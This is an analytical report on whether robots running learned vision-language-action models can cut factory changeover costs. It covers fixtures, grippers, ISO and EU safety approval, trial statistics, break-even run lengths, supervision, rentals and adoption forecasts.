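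Inbolt, which sells a competing product, also argues that factories don't need VLAs for this because they already know their parts and tasks, and that a VLA replaces one kind of custom engineering with another. The argument is convincing for rigid parts but, like the case for planning software, weaker for ribbon cables. The Siemens trial supports the second claim, since engineers there had to add fixtures, lighting and new fingertips for a robot run by a VLA.

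Whether a camera can replace a precise fixture depends on the tolerance. If the errors are independent, they combine roughly as

total error = √(location error² + robot error² + grip error²)

Suppose a camera locates a socket to within 0.3 mm, the robot is accurate to 0.1 mm, and the plug shifts by up to 0.1 mm in the gripper. The combined error, taken as a root sum of squares, is about 0.33 mm, too much for a phone connector that allows 0.2 mm. A fixture that locates the socket to within 0.05 mm reduces the combined error to 0.15 mm. Without the fixture, the robot needs another way to find the socket, such as by touch. If that takes two seconds, it adds 10 percent to a 20-second cycle.

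A learning robot may still need a fixture, but often a simpler one. A technician might 3D-print a rough holder overnight, whereas a precise metal one can take a machine shop weeks. Neither Siemens nor AgiBot has published how much time this saves.

Part feeding can become simpler in the same way. A robot that can pick a cable out of a bin doesn't need a tray that presents every cable at the right angle. But picking from a bin takes longer and introduces failures such as picking up two parts at once. Human workers also need parts supplied to them, but a bin within reach is usually enough.

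### End effectors

A model cannot replace gripper fingers that don't fit a new part. A factory can buy a simple gripper and change its fingertips, use a tool changer to swap whole grippers, or buy a hand that can hold many shapes. The prices in this table are rough and vary with size, sensors and supplier.

| End effector | Range of parts | Durability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-finger gripper | Mostly rigid parts that fit its opening, often with new fingertips for a new shape | Often millions of cycles | A few thousand dollars |
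| Tool changer | Whatever the tools in its rack can handle | Often a million changes or more | Hundreds of dollars if manual, thousands if automatic, plus the tools |
| Dexterous hand | Many shapes, soft parts and tools made for people | Usually lower and less well documented | A few thousand dollars to more than $100,000 |

The robots in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* had ordinary two-finger grippers, which is probably one reason they could not easily curl a bag as a person does. Robotic hands have shown more range, with the same pair handling foam covers, a rigid control unit and a wire harness in the BMW study. But *AI-Powered Robotics in Industrial Production*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPT, reports that current factory pilots are limited to grasping, moving and placing objects, and lists robotic hands among the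 hardware that needs further development.

A robot hand's durability may matter more than its purchase price. A station with a 20-second cycle that runs 6,000 hours a year completes about 1.1 million cycles. If a $10,000 hand wore out after 300,000 cycles, the factory would spend about $36,000 a year on hands. At the temporary wage in Zhengzhou, staffing the station with one worker on each of two shifts would cost about $25,000 a year in total.

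A hand that can stay on the robot through a changeover may also save staff from recording new demonstrations, because new fingertips change what the robot's cameras and touch sensors detect. Human workers use their own hands and cheap tools such as tweezers and screwdrivers.

### Safety approval

ISO 10218-2, the international standard for robot cells, defines a robot application to include the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment as well as the robot (ISO, 2025). A factory that changes its product therefore changes the application, even if it leaves the robot in place.

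A specialist assesses the risk by describing how people will use and might misuse the cell, identifying the hazards, and estimating how likely each one is to hurt someone and how badly. The factory must then remove or reduce any risk that is too high. The risk depends heavily on the payload, which ISO illustrates by contrasting a small hot bolt with a large box of paper tissues. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because a company can validate only a whole application as collaborative. For example, a light arm that is safe near people while it holds a cable may be dangerous when it holds a screwdriver.

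Learning makes this assessment harder in one respect. A specialist can watch everything a programmed robot will do, but a robot running a learned model may move differently each time, and differently again after retraining. A practical solution is to keep the safety functions outside the model. A separate controller limits the arm's speed and reach, and a scanner stops it when someone comes close. If the assessment covers every movement the arm could make within those limits, staff can retrain the model without repeating that part. However, the robot then has to work behind a fence or more slowly. Many of the pilots that Fraunhofer IPT describes still take place in restricted or marked areas.

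According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, the old standard set one reliability level for nearly all safety functions. The 2025 standard lets designers use a default level for each function or work out the level from a detailed risk assessment. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* points out that factories that build their own cells have to do this work too, because the requirements apply to whoever integrates the robot.

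### When a modified cell needs approval again

In Europe, the answer will soon come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, a date that RISE's *Webinar*, a Swedish research institute's briefing from autumn 2026, still gives. A factory that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties and must assess the machine's conformity again. A modification is substantial only if:

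- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk; and
- it requires either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

Retraining a robot for a slightly larger tablet would rarely meet all three conditions, but adding a hot-glue dispenser behind a new guard might. Smaller changes still call for a check that the original risk assessment covers them. Suppliers can speed up these checks by assessing a range of products and grippers in advance, which turns much of the safety work into external setup.

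American standards address the same problem from the user's side. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the American robot standard now has a third part, absent from the international standard, on what users must do to keep installed cells safe. Robots on wheels need additional checks because ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards of their movement around a factory. ANSI's (2026) American standard for users of mobile robots emphasizes managing changes to both the robot's application and its surroundings. A factory can roll a robot like AgiBot's to another station in minutes, but someone must assess that station first.

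### Safety functions that learn

European law is much stricter when machine learning performs the safety function, for example by detecting a person on camera and stopping the arm. If the system has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour," the manufacturer must have an outside body assess it. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The control system of a self-evolving machine must also keep it within its defined task and movement space, which could be a problem for robots that improvise.

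It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that stopped learning before it left the supplier. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads "self-evolving" as including behavior learned in training. If regulators agree, most cameras that use machine learning to protect people will need outside assessment, and retraining one could require another.

A VLA that only plugs in cables should avoid most of this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, amends the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. It clarifies that, under the AI Act, AI intended only for automation, or for quality control unrelated to safety, does not perform a safety function. In a memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), the British government expects relatively few machines to count as high-risk for now.

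The amendment also moves the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation, but the European Commission has until August 2028 to write the details. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until then, and the Machinery Regulation's basic safety requirements still apply. Ståhl and Romani object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026) that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The uncertainty gives a factory that wants fast changeovers another reason to keep learned models out of its safety functions.

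### Quality approval

Retraining a model changes the process, even if the robot, gripper and parts stay the same. When one set of weights controls several tasks, training on the new tablet can also change how the robot handles the old one. Engineers can limit this problem by using LoRA to keep a separate set of added weights for each product, which leaves the old product's weights exactly as the customer approved them.

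Electronics factories usually begin a run with a first-article check. Inspectors compare the first unit or first few units with the drawings, parts list and electrical specification before the run continues. On a circuit board, they confirm that each component is the right one, in the right place and the right way round. They might open a tablet's case to check that the cable is fully latched.

Customers often want more than this. A contract typically requires the manufacturer to tell the customer about any significant change to an approved process and wait for agreement, and the customer may test sample units with heat, vibration and drops for days or weeks. Their caution is reasonable because factory tests miss some defects, as the payday failures at the phone factory showed.

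Human lines also go through first-article checks and customer approval, but a phone factory can replace many of its workers in a season without asking the customer to approve the new ones. The customer has approved the instructions and the training, and relies on people to follow them. A robot supplier could reasonably object, since new workers affect quality too. But until customers accept a standard way to test retrained models, robots may need more approvals than people do.

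### How many trials are enough?

A first-article check can show that a robot is able to do the job, but not how often it fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a factory can be 95 percent confident that the robot fails at most 0.1 percent of the time. A perfect run through one of Siemens' 30-bag bins would have shown, with the same confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 10 percent.

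| Success rate to show | Trials without a failure | Time at 20 seconds each | Time at 90 seconds each, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 1.7 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 17 hours | 75 hours |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 167 hours | 750 hours |

The robot has to be much more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. For a 90 percent chance, it would have to fail about once in 28,000. A single failure raises the number of trials needed from 3,000 to about 4,700. The trials also have to resemble production. Failures often come in clusters, for example when a fingertip wears down or a new batch of cables is stiffer, so 3,000 trials with one batch are weak evidence of how the robot will perform with the next.

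This rule favors long runs. A phone line that makes 200 units an hour completes 3,000 trials in 15 hours, and can sell the phones that pass inspection. A contract manufacturer with an order for 500 controllers could finish the whole order without a failure and still have shown a success rate of only 99.4 percent. It could combine results from similar products, but that would support a claim about the average product, not about each one. It may have to inspect every unit instead.

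However, a factory does not always need a 99.9 percent success rate. Phone assembly lines already recover most of the phones that fail at first by retesting them. If a test catches the robot's mistakes and staff can fix them cheaply, the failures mainly add time. The strict target matters most for mistakes that damage a product or go unnoticed.

### What human lines also need

Robot learning could shorten or lengthen ramp-up. A robot can start at full speed, while people speed up with practice. But whereas an engineer can correct one number if a programmed robot misses a socket by half a millimeter, a robot running a learned model that misses one socket in 50 may require staff to record corrections, retrain the model and test it again. The customer may also want to approve the new version.

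Changeover time counts against robots only to the extent that it exceeds what a human line needs. The invented figures below divide the ten-day changeover into stages and compare it with the changeover of a human line making the same product. The stages are assumed to happen one after another.

| Stage | Learning robot | With instant training | Human line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixtures, end effectors and feeding | 2.5 days | 2.5 days | 1.5 days |
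| Training | 4 days | 0 | 1 day |
| Safety approval | 0.5 days | 0.5 days | 0 |
| Quality approval | 1.5 days | 1.5 days | 1 day |
| Ramp-up | 1.5 days | 1.5 days | 2 days |
| Total | 10 days | 6 days | 5.5 days |

Instant training shortens the robot's changeover by only 40 percent, but it cuts the human lead from four and a half days to half a day. The other stages then determine which changeover is faster. The robot moves ahead if a simpler fixture saves it one more day, but if its gripper fingers arrive a week late, the human lead grows to seven and a half days.

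## At what run length does a learning robot cost less than people?

In a high-wage country, a learning robot might become cheaper than people at a run length of about 14,000 units, if each changeover costs $2,000. That estimate depends heavily on wages, the robot's speed and how often it fails. At the wages of a Chinese phone factory, the same robot would cost more than people at any run length. Cheaper changeovers shorten the run needed to break even, but they rarely help if the robot costs more per unit than people once it is running.

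### The cost of one good unit

Each run has a one-time cost and a cost that grows with every unit:

cost per good unit = S/N + v

S is the reconfiguration cost, N is the run length and v is the running cost per unit. The running cost depends on what the station costs per hour (h), how many units it makes per hour (q), how often it fails (f) and what each failure costs (e):

v = h/q + f · e

Setting the robot's cost per unit equal to the human cost and solving for N gives the break-even run length:

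N* = (S_robot − S_people) / (v_people − v_robot)

The numerator is the extra cost of the robot's changeover, and the denominator is what the robot then saves on each unit. Faster learning reduces only the numerator. If the robot's running cost is higher than the human one, no run is long enough to recover the extra changeover cost. A robot with a higher running cost could still be cheaper on short runs if its changeover cost less than the human one.

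### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative. They describe one station doing a simple assembly job in a high-wage country and leave out failures for now.

| | Reconfiguration cost | Cost per hour | Units per hour | Running cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $200 | $30 | 120 | $0.25 |
| Learning robot | $2,000 | $10 | 80 | $0.125 |
| Conventional automation | $40,000 | $12 | 240 | $0.05 |

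The $200 pays for a little under seven hours of a worker's time, for instruction and the slow first units. The $2,000 could consist of $1,200 for staff time (30 hours at $40 an hour) and $800 for robot fingertips, a simple holder and checks. Eight hours of demonstrations would require about that much staff time.

The robot's changeover costs $1,800 more than the human one, and the robot then saves 12.5 cents per unit, so it breaks even at 14,400 units, or 180 hours of production. Conventional automation becomes cheaper than the robot at about 507,000 units.

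| Run length | People | Learning robot | Conventional automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $0.65 | $4.13 | $80.05 |
| 14,400 | $0.26 | $0.26 | $2.83 |
| 100,000 | $0.25 | $0.15 | $0.45 |
| 507,000 | $0.25 | $0.13 | $0.13 |
| 1,200,000 | $0.25 | $0.13 | $0.08 |

Without the learning robot, people would be cheapest for runs of up to 199,000 units, and conventional automation would be cheapest for longer runs. The robot therefore replaces people on some runs below that threshold and conventional automation on some above it, so people remain cheapest only for short runs.

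For an order of 500 units, the robot saves $62.50 in running costs, so its whole changeover can cost at most $262.50. Preparing a robot with two hours of demonstrations costs $320 to $380 in staff time alone. A robot that learned from five minutes of data might stay within the limit, but only on an easy task and with a gripper that already fits.

For repeat orders, the break-even run falls to 800 units if the factory keeps the trained model and the holder and the second changeover costs $300. Copying the trained model to other lines also lowers the break-even run. A manufacturer with 50 identical lines could spread $1,200 of training across them at $24 per line. With the other $800, each line's changeover would cost $824, and the robots would break even at about 5,000 units per line.

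### Low wages, slow robots and failures

At a wage of $6 an hour, people cost 5 cents per unit and the robot still costs 12.5 cents, so the robot never costs less. Conventional automation doesn't either, because its running cost only matches that of people and its changeover is far more expensive. In this example, the robot can cost less than people at some run length only if labor costs more than $15 an hour. Temporary workers at Foxconn's Zhengzhou plant earned about $4.20 an hour in August 2026.

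Without failures, the robot's running cost is lower only if

h_robot / h_people < q_robot / q_people

A robot that works at half a person's speed must therefore cost less than half as much per hour. According to Eastmoney's *出货已超4万台 工厂准备好为“人形”买单了吗？* (2026), Xiaomi's humanoid works at 70 to 80 percent of human speed on tasks of three to five seconds, but at about 30 percent on sequences longer than a minute. To undercut a worker who costs $30 an hour, it would have to cost less than $21 to $24 an hour on the short tasks and less than $9 on the long ones. The $10 robot in the example would save money only on the short tasks.

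Speed matters less when the line sets the pace. Longcheer's tablet line needs one tablet every 11.25 seconds, and its robots deliver one every nine to 11 seconds, as 第一财经 reported in *速度不及人工、成本高于机械臂，3C代工厂为何重押人形机器人？* (2026). A worker needed only nine seconds and looked after seven test machines, while a robot looks after four. But the extra speed was useful to Longcheer only if it could use fewer people, and it had eight inspectors where it now has eight robots.

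Suppose that each failure costs $3, the cost of six minutes of a worker's time. A failure rate of 1 percent raises the break-even run from 14,400 to about 19,000 units. Above about 4.2 percent, the robot costs more per unit than people, so it never breaks even. If each failure ruined a $400 phone instead, the robot would have to fail less than once in 3,200 units to break even at any run length.

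People make mistakes too, so the comparison should count only the difference in failure costs. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's robot succeeds 98 percent of the time at a station that fits self-tapping nuts, one percentage point less than people. If a human failure costs as much as a robot failure, the robot's penalty at that station is about 1 percent.

The robot's design also affects the cost of a failure. A customer of the Chinese robot maker Topstar considered dozens of suppliers and kept two, both of which make wheeled robots. According to Eastmoney, a single item in a precision workshop is often worth tens of thousands of yuan, and a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on it, while a wheeled robot just stops.

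### What a robot costs per hour

The $10 in the example is plausible, but so is almost any figure from $1 to $30, because robot prices vary so much. The Chinese company Unitree sells its G1 humanoid from 85,000 yuan, according to CNR's *“从每天一万三，降到每天三千九！”人形机器人行业迎来商业化大考* (2026). Unitree's humanoids sold for 166,000 yuan on average, and about 70 percent went to researchers, according to Huxiu's *具身机器人的万亿狂欢，在等待工厂的一张复购单* (2026). AgiBot's G2, the model at Longcheer, costs several hundred thousand yuan. One leading developer says its humanoid costs several hundred thousand dollars, according to Edwards's *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop* (2026).

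*How Physical AI Rewrites the Economics of Manufacturing Automation* (Harshad, 2026), published by the automation supplier Vention, gives a more complete budget, with about $107,000 for the cell, $34,000 for safety assessment and deployment, and $25,000 for the AI model. The table converts these prices into hourly costs, assuming 300,000 yuan for the G2 and $300,000 for the expensive humanoid.

| Robot | Price | Per hour over 10,000 hours | Per hour over 20,000 hours |
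|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | $12,600 | $1.30 | $0.60 |
| Average Unitree humanoid | $24,700 | $2.50 | $1.20 |
| AgiBot G2 | $45,000 | $4.50 | $2.20 |
| Vention cell, deployed | $166,000 | $16.60 | $8.30 |
| Expensive humanoid | $300,000 | $30.00 | $15.00 |

Only the Vention figure includes deployment, and none includes maintenance, so the cheap robots cost more than they appear to. Their lifetimes are also uncertain. Industry insiders told 第一财经 that a robot must run for more than 10,000 hours before a factory can judge its reliability and upkeep. By late June, the robots at Longcheer had accumulated nearly 3,000 hours on the line.

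Harshad concludes that the cell can pay for itself in less than two years, but this depends on generous assumptions. Harshad assumes the cell replaces one $55,000 worker on each of two shifts, apparently with no loss of output and no supervision. The $25,000 for the AI model is calculated by subtracting the other costs from the budget that an 18-month payback target allows, so it is what a factory could afford rather than what a model costs.

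Longcheer's ordinary workers each earn 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month, or 144,000 to 168,000 yuan over two years, before social insurance and subsidies. So when AgiBot equates a G2's price with two years of labor, it probably means the labor of two workers, one on each shift. An industry source told 第一财经 that new electronics products now appear about every six months. If so, a G2 running two shifts would have to work on about four successive products to recover its price, and one running a single shift about eight, without counting maintenance, engineers or changeovers.

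### How many robots can one person supervise?

Supervision can easily cost more than the robot. Edwards, the chief technology officer of Plus One Robotics, writes that one person can supervise 50 or more robots by stepping in only when something unusual happens, while direct teleoperation requires one person per robot. The company sells parcel-handling robots supervised this way, so the figure is most credible for warehouses.

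The number of robots one person can supervise depends on how often the robots fail. A robot that makes 80 units an hour and fails on 1 percent of them needs help 0.8 times an hour. If each failure takes six minutes to fix, the robot needs 4.8 minutes of someone's time per hour, so one person can look after at most 12 such robots. To supervise 50, that person would need robots that fail no more than once in 400 units.

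The next table adds a $30 supervisor to the $10 robot. The supervisor replaces the $3 failure charge, because including both would count the same minutes twice.

| Robots per supervisor | Highest failure rate one person can handle | Running cost per unit | Break-even run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | $0.50 | None |
| 4 | 3.1% | $0.22 | 57,600 |
| 10 | 1.25% | $0.16 | 20,600 |
| 50 | 0.25% | $0.13 | 15,300 |

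The robots can break even only if the supervisor oversees more than three of them. Going from four robots to ten matters much more than from ten to 50. These ratios are upper limits because they assume that the supervisor is always busy and that no two robots fail at once.

Engineers cost more than supervisors, and robot makers say less about them. Huxiu's *人形机器人租金暴跌，厂商为什么还在铺渠道？* (2026) argues that distributing robots will become profitable at scale only when each robot needs fewer engineers. If every new order requires new programming, debugging and an on-site team, the supplier is still selling projects. In the cost model, S includes the cost of engineers who leave after the changeover, and h includes the cost of those who stay.

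### Paying for idle robots

A robot's owner pays for it even when it is idle. Suppose the $10 an hour is entirely capital cost, from a robot that costs $40,000 and works 4,000 hours a year.

| Use of the robot | Hours a year | Cost per hour | Break-even run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the clock | 8,760 | $4.57 | 9,300 |
| Two shifts | 4,000 | $10.00 | 14,400 |
| 12 hours a day, five days a week | 3,120 | $12.82 | 20,100 |
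| One shift | 2,000 | $20.00 | None |

Halving the hours doubles the cost to $20 and removes the advantage over people. Ken Macken, the head of Workr, told Robotics & Automation News that suppliers sell traditional robots on the assumption that they will run 24 hours a day, and that the third row might be more realistic. Macken has an interest in saying this because he sells robot labor by the hour, but many factories do run only one or two shifts.

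In this example, a factory should buy robots only for work that will keep them busy more than 2,000 hours a year. It can hire people for the rest, which is roughly what Longcheer plans to do.

Once a factory owns the robot, an extra hour of work in a slack month adds almost nothing to its capital cost, so running it costs close to nothing and the break-even run falls to 7,200 units. It can therefore make sense to give an idle robot a job that would not have justified buying it. When demand peaks, the robot would have to leave more valuable work to do the same job.

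This is Longcheer's main argument for a robot that costs more and works more slowly than a robot arm. The company still considers arms the best choice for a single operation. But the first order for a new product is now often the largest, the industry source said, and equipment that suits only that product loses its value as volume falls. A robot that can move to another product keeps its value if moving it is cheap.

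### Renting robots for the peak season

A factory could also rent robots for the peak. The rental company would then need another customer for the slow months, probably with a different job. A robot that learns new jobs quickly suits this arrangement better than a programmed one, so product flexibility could provide some of the volume flexibility that robots lack.

Moving a robot also costs money, however. If a factory rented one for 1,000 hours at $10 an hour and spent $5,000 on installing it, checking its safety and sending it back, the total would come to $15 an hour. The break-even run would double to 28,800 units.

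*Renting robots, by the month* (Liu, 2026) reports that China's robot rental market exceeded 1 billion yuan in 2025 and that the research firm iiMedia expects it to exceed 10 billion in 2026. In June 2026 the government encouraged leasing and pay-per-use to reduce customers' upfront costs. A development zone in Beijing pays 10 percent of the rent for qualifying projects.

Most demand in this market comes from outside manufacturing. More than 95 percent of demand in January 2026 was for short-term rentals, mainly for company parties, promotions and tourism, according to Caijing's *机器人“时薪”暴跌七成，租赁市场告别猎奇红利* (2026). Light industry accounted for about 10 percent of orders on Qingtianzu, a large rental platform. None of these accounts describes a factory that rented robots for a seasonal peak and then returned them.

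Robot rents have fallen by more than 70 percent but are still far above factory wages. In October 2026, renting a Unitree humanoid with a technician cost a little under 3,000 yuan a day, or about $37 an hour over a 12-hour day. That is nearly nine times the temporary wage at Zhengzhou. According to Huxiu, rents fell because robots became plentiful, but the cost of the people who set them up did not fall with them. Robots probably need more setup for factory work than for a dance.

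Current rents may not cover suppliers' costs, either. One household robot rents for 3,000 yuan a month but costs more than 20,000 yuan to build. Its maker's co-founder told Liu that some cheap household rentals exist mainly to collect training data. When customers pay by use, the maker also bears the risk that the robot wears out early or becomes obsolete. Once makers stop subsidizing their customers, they will have to include that risk in the price.

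Workr offers robots at $25 an hour with no upfront payment, which is closer to what a factory needs. In the example, a robot making 80 units an hour would cost 31 cents per unit, more than people cost. It would have to make more than 100 units an hour to cost less. At 108, or 90 percent of a worker's speed, it would break even after a run of 97,200 units. Macken says customers can stop paying if the robot doesn't perform, but doesn't say how short a contract can be, which matters for a three-month peak.

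Many electronics factories are busy at the same time, before the autumn launches and the holidays, which creates a further problem for rental companies. If the factories all rented robots for those months, rents would rise, just as hiring bonuses do at Zhengzhou. A rental company would need customers with a different busy season, and robots that could also do those customers' work well.

### How failures add up along a line

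A failure at one station can stop the others. If n stations each succeed with probability p and fail independently, the share of units that pass through the whole line without a failure is p^n. For a line of 50 stations, *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* gives this share as 60.5 percent when each station is 99 percent reliable, 95.1 percent at 99.9 percent reliability, and 99.5 percent at 99.99 percent.

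Suppose all 50 stations have the $10 robot, which takes 45 seconds per unit, and any failure stops the whole line for one minute. At 99 percent reliability, there is an average of one failure for every two units, which adds an average of 30 seconds to each unit.

| Reliability per station | Units without a failure | Seconds per unit | Break-even run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 75 | 43,200 |
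| 99.9% | 95.1% | 48 | 15,400 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 45.3 | 14,500 |

Going from 99 to 99.9 percent shortens the break-even run by almost two thirds, and the next step hardly changes it. Scrap and repair would raise these figures. A few spare units between stations would lower them, because the other robots could keep working during a short stop. Phone assembly lines staffed by people also have frequent failures, but a quick retest clears most of them.

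Reliability figures can be compared only if they measure the same thing. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* defines reliability as the chance that a robot works a whole shift without help, but then treats 99 percent reliability as one failure per 100 operations. A robot with a 99 percent chance of making each unit successfully has only about a 0.2 percent chance of finishing a 640-unit shift without a failure.

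### Can one batch pay for the factory?

In the same paper, Fang, Tao and Li argue that robots that adapt quickly will make very small production runs profitable, and that manufacturing will therefore spread from a few large factories to many small ones. They calculate the smallest profitable batch as

minimum batch = (facility + equipment + switching + labor) / (price − variable cost)

The formula wrongly charges the building and the machines to a single batch, although a factory uses them for many. Suppose a plant for industrial controllers costs $1 million, and each controller sells for $20 more than its variable cost, including labor. With a $40,000 changeover, the formula gives a minimum batch of 52,000 controllers. Cutting the changeover to $2,000 lowers the minimum only to 50,100. The formula therefore implies that faster changeovers hardly matter, which is the opposite of what Fang,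 Tao and Li want to show.

They do say that the fixed costs are amortized, meaning spread over time. But then a batch should pay for the hours it occupies the plant, and a longer batch should pay more. If the plant lasts 20,000 hours, it costs $50 an hour, or $5 per controller at ten controllers an hour. That leaves $15 per controller to cover the changeover:

minimum batch = S / (price − variable cost − plant cost per unit)

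The minimum run is now about 2,700 controllers with the $40,000 changeover and 133 with the $2,000 one. The corrected formula supports the claim about small batches much better than the original does.

It gives less support to small factories. A batch of 500 controllers contributes $8,000 toward the plant after covering a $2,000 changeover, so the plant needs 125 such batches to recover its $1 million. With a $40,000 changeover, each batch would lose $30,000. The batches can be small, but the plant still has to sell 62,500 controllers. A factory that serves one city may not find that many customers, and its robots would then stand idle. Fang, Tao and Li describe the capability thresholds in their paper as order-of-magnitude estimates that still need testing. Those tests should also measure how many hours a year a small local factory could keep its robots busy.

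## What does faster changeover imply for the timing of automation?

Faster changeovers will probably bring robots into many more loading, packing and kitting jobs within a few years, starting where wages are high. Work with connectors and screws should follow. Cable handling and whole-product assembly also require better robot hands and higher reliability, so people may still do most of that work into the 2030s. All of this would happen sooner if each robot a factory bought made the next changeover cheaper, but nobody has measured whether it does.

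### Could cheaper changeovers feed on themselves?

The argument that they could has five steps:

1. The cost of changing a robot over to a new product falls.
2. More production runs become worth automating.
3. Factories buy more robots.
4. The robots record data as they work.
5. Suppliers use the data to train better models, which lowers the cost of changeovers again.

Training a robot clearly takes less work than it used to, since a few hours of demonstrations can now be enough for some tasks. The evidence that whole changeovers have become faster is weaker. They still require fixtures and approvals, and no factory has published a measured time for switching products.

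The number of additional runs worth automating depends on the orders a factory gets. In the earlier cost example, cutting the robot's changeover cost from $2,000 to $1,000 lowers the break-even run from 14,400 units to 6,400. A factory with many orders between those sizes would have reason to add robots. A factory that gets only 500-unit orders would not, nor would one that pays its workers $6 an hour.

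Factories also buy robots for reasons unrelated to changeovers. In 2025, industrial robot installations rose 20 percent in China and 12 percent in the United States but fell 19 percent in Japan and 8 percent in Germany, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Manufacturers in all four countries could buy much the same technology, so demand for their products and access to finance probably explain much of the difference.

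Factory robots could record a great deal of data. About 2,900 of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were for manufacturing, based on the shares in Counterpoint Research (2026). If each worked 4,000 hours a year, they would record more than 11 million hours a year, over 20 times what Generalist used to pretrain GEN-1. But most of that data would show the same few movements. Models learn more from failures, and good robots rarely fail: those at Longcheer succeeded 99.99 percent of the time.

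The last step has the least evidence. Physical Intelligence reports that when it added data from Weave's laundry robots to its pretraining, the robots missed two or more grasps in a row 42 percent less often. This shows that data from a job improves performance at the same job, but changeovers depend on whether data from one product reduces the work of teaching a robot another. A supplier could test this by training two copies of a model, one with a year of data from other factories and one without, and counting the demonstrations each needs for a new product.

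The strength of the loop depends on two numbers. Let a be the percentage by which factories' robot data grows when changeover costs fall by 1 percent, and b the percentage by which changeover costs fall when the data grows by 1 percent. For small changes, and if a · b is below 1,

total fall in cost = initial fall / (1 − a · b)

If a is 2 and b is 0.1, the loop turns an initial 1 percent fall in costs into a total fall of 1.25 percent. If a · b reached 1, each round of cost reductions would be at least as large as the one before, and costs would keep falling until something else stopped them.

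The other stages of a changeover make a self-sustaining loop unlikely for now. Suppose training is 40 percent of the changeover cost, and 1 percent more data makes training 0.3 percent cheaper. Then b is 0.12, and a would have to be more than 8 for the loop to sustain itself. Both inputs are guesses, but the example shows why the loop is weaker when a factory still waits weeks for a fixture. Each round also takes time, because someone has to build and install the robots before they can record data.

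### Which jobs will robots take first?

The likely order follows from how much error each job tolerates and how much a failure costs.

| Job | Where robots probably start | Measurement that would show it has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Loading and unloading | Runs of tens of thousands of units, then small repeat orders | A factory's own staff switch between two named products, from the last good unit to full speed, within one shift |
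| Packing and kitting | Warehouses, then factories with many similar items | People help for less than five minutes per shift, including when the robot handles new items |
| Connectors and screws | Long runs on many identical lines | 3,000 operations in a row without a failure or hidden damage, and again within two days of a design change |
| Cables and whole-product assembly | The longest runs, or expensive products such as servers | Labor per unit falls by half and stays there through the next two product models, using the same robots |

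Loading is automated first because the parts are usually rigid and a test machine can signal to the robot whether it succeeded. Longcheer's robots already meet the reliability requirement, so the missing evidence is a measurement of how long they take to switch products. Packing allows even larger errors, but the items being packed vary more. Ultra's robots needed help for about 17 minutes per shift, so they would have to improve more than threefold.

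The timing of automation depends on run length as well as difficulty, because a phone maker can spread the cost of training over dozens of lines. Robots may therefore start plugging in connectors on long phone runs at about the same time as they start loading machines for small batches. They would start plugging in connectors for small batches later.

If models keep improving at their recent pace, robots could routinely do loading and simple packing in high-wage factories by about 2029, and connector work by the early 2030s. These dates are rough guesses. A successful product change at Longcheer would support an earlier date for loading, and another year without one would suggest a later date.

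### How many robots are there?

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. They installed over 600,000 that year, and the International Federation of Robotics expects annual installations to grow about 7 percent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. The federation also expects easier programming and integration to lower deployment costs, so its forecast already includes some of the progress described here and still shows no sudden acceleration.

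Electronics is already a large market for industrial robots. China's electrical and electronics industry installed 96,400 in 2025, up 16 percent, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That is nearly twice the number of humanoids that Counterpoint Research expects to be shipped worldwide in 2026.

Humanoid output is growing much faster, although estimates vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that, for the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipments worldwide and another firm counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. By Counterpoint's count, shipments nearly quadrupled in a year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that worldwide shipments passed 38,000 in the first nine months.

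These numbers are small next to the manufacturing workforce. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* give a world average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. With 5 million robots, that implies about 330 million employees. The 2024 figures in its *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) imply only about 260 million, so the federation has probably changed its method or its employment data.

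The table below assumes that about a tenth of these people, or 30 million, do assembly and related handling, and that one robot covers two shifts and so replaces two workers. Replacing all 30 million would then take 15 million robots. The humanoid rows start from 6,500 robots for manufacturing in 2026, which is 13 percent of the 50,000 shipments that Counterpoint Research forecasts.

| Type of robot | Output in 2026 | Growth per year | Year in which total output since 2026 reaches 15 million |
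|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids for manufacturing | 6,500 | 25% | 2054 |
| Humanoids for manufacturing | 6,500 | 50% | 2043 |
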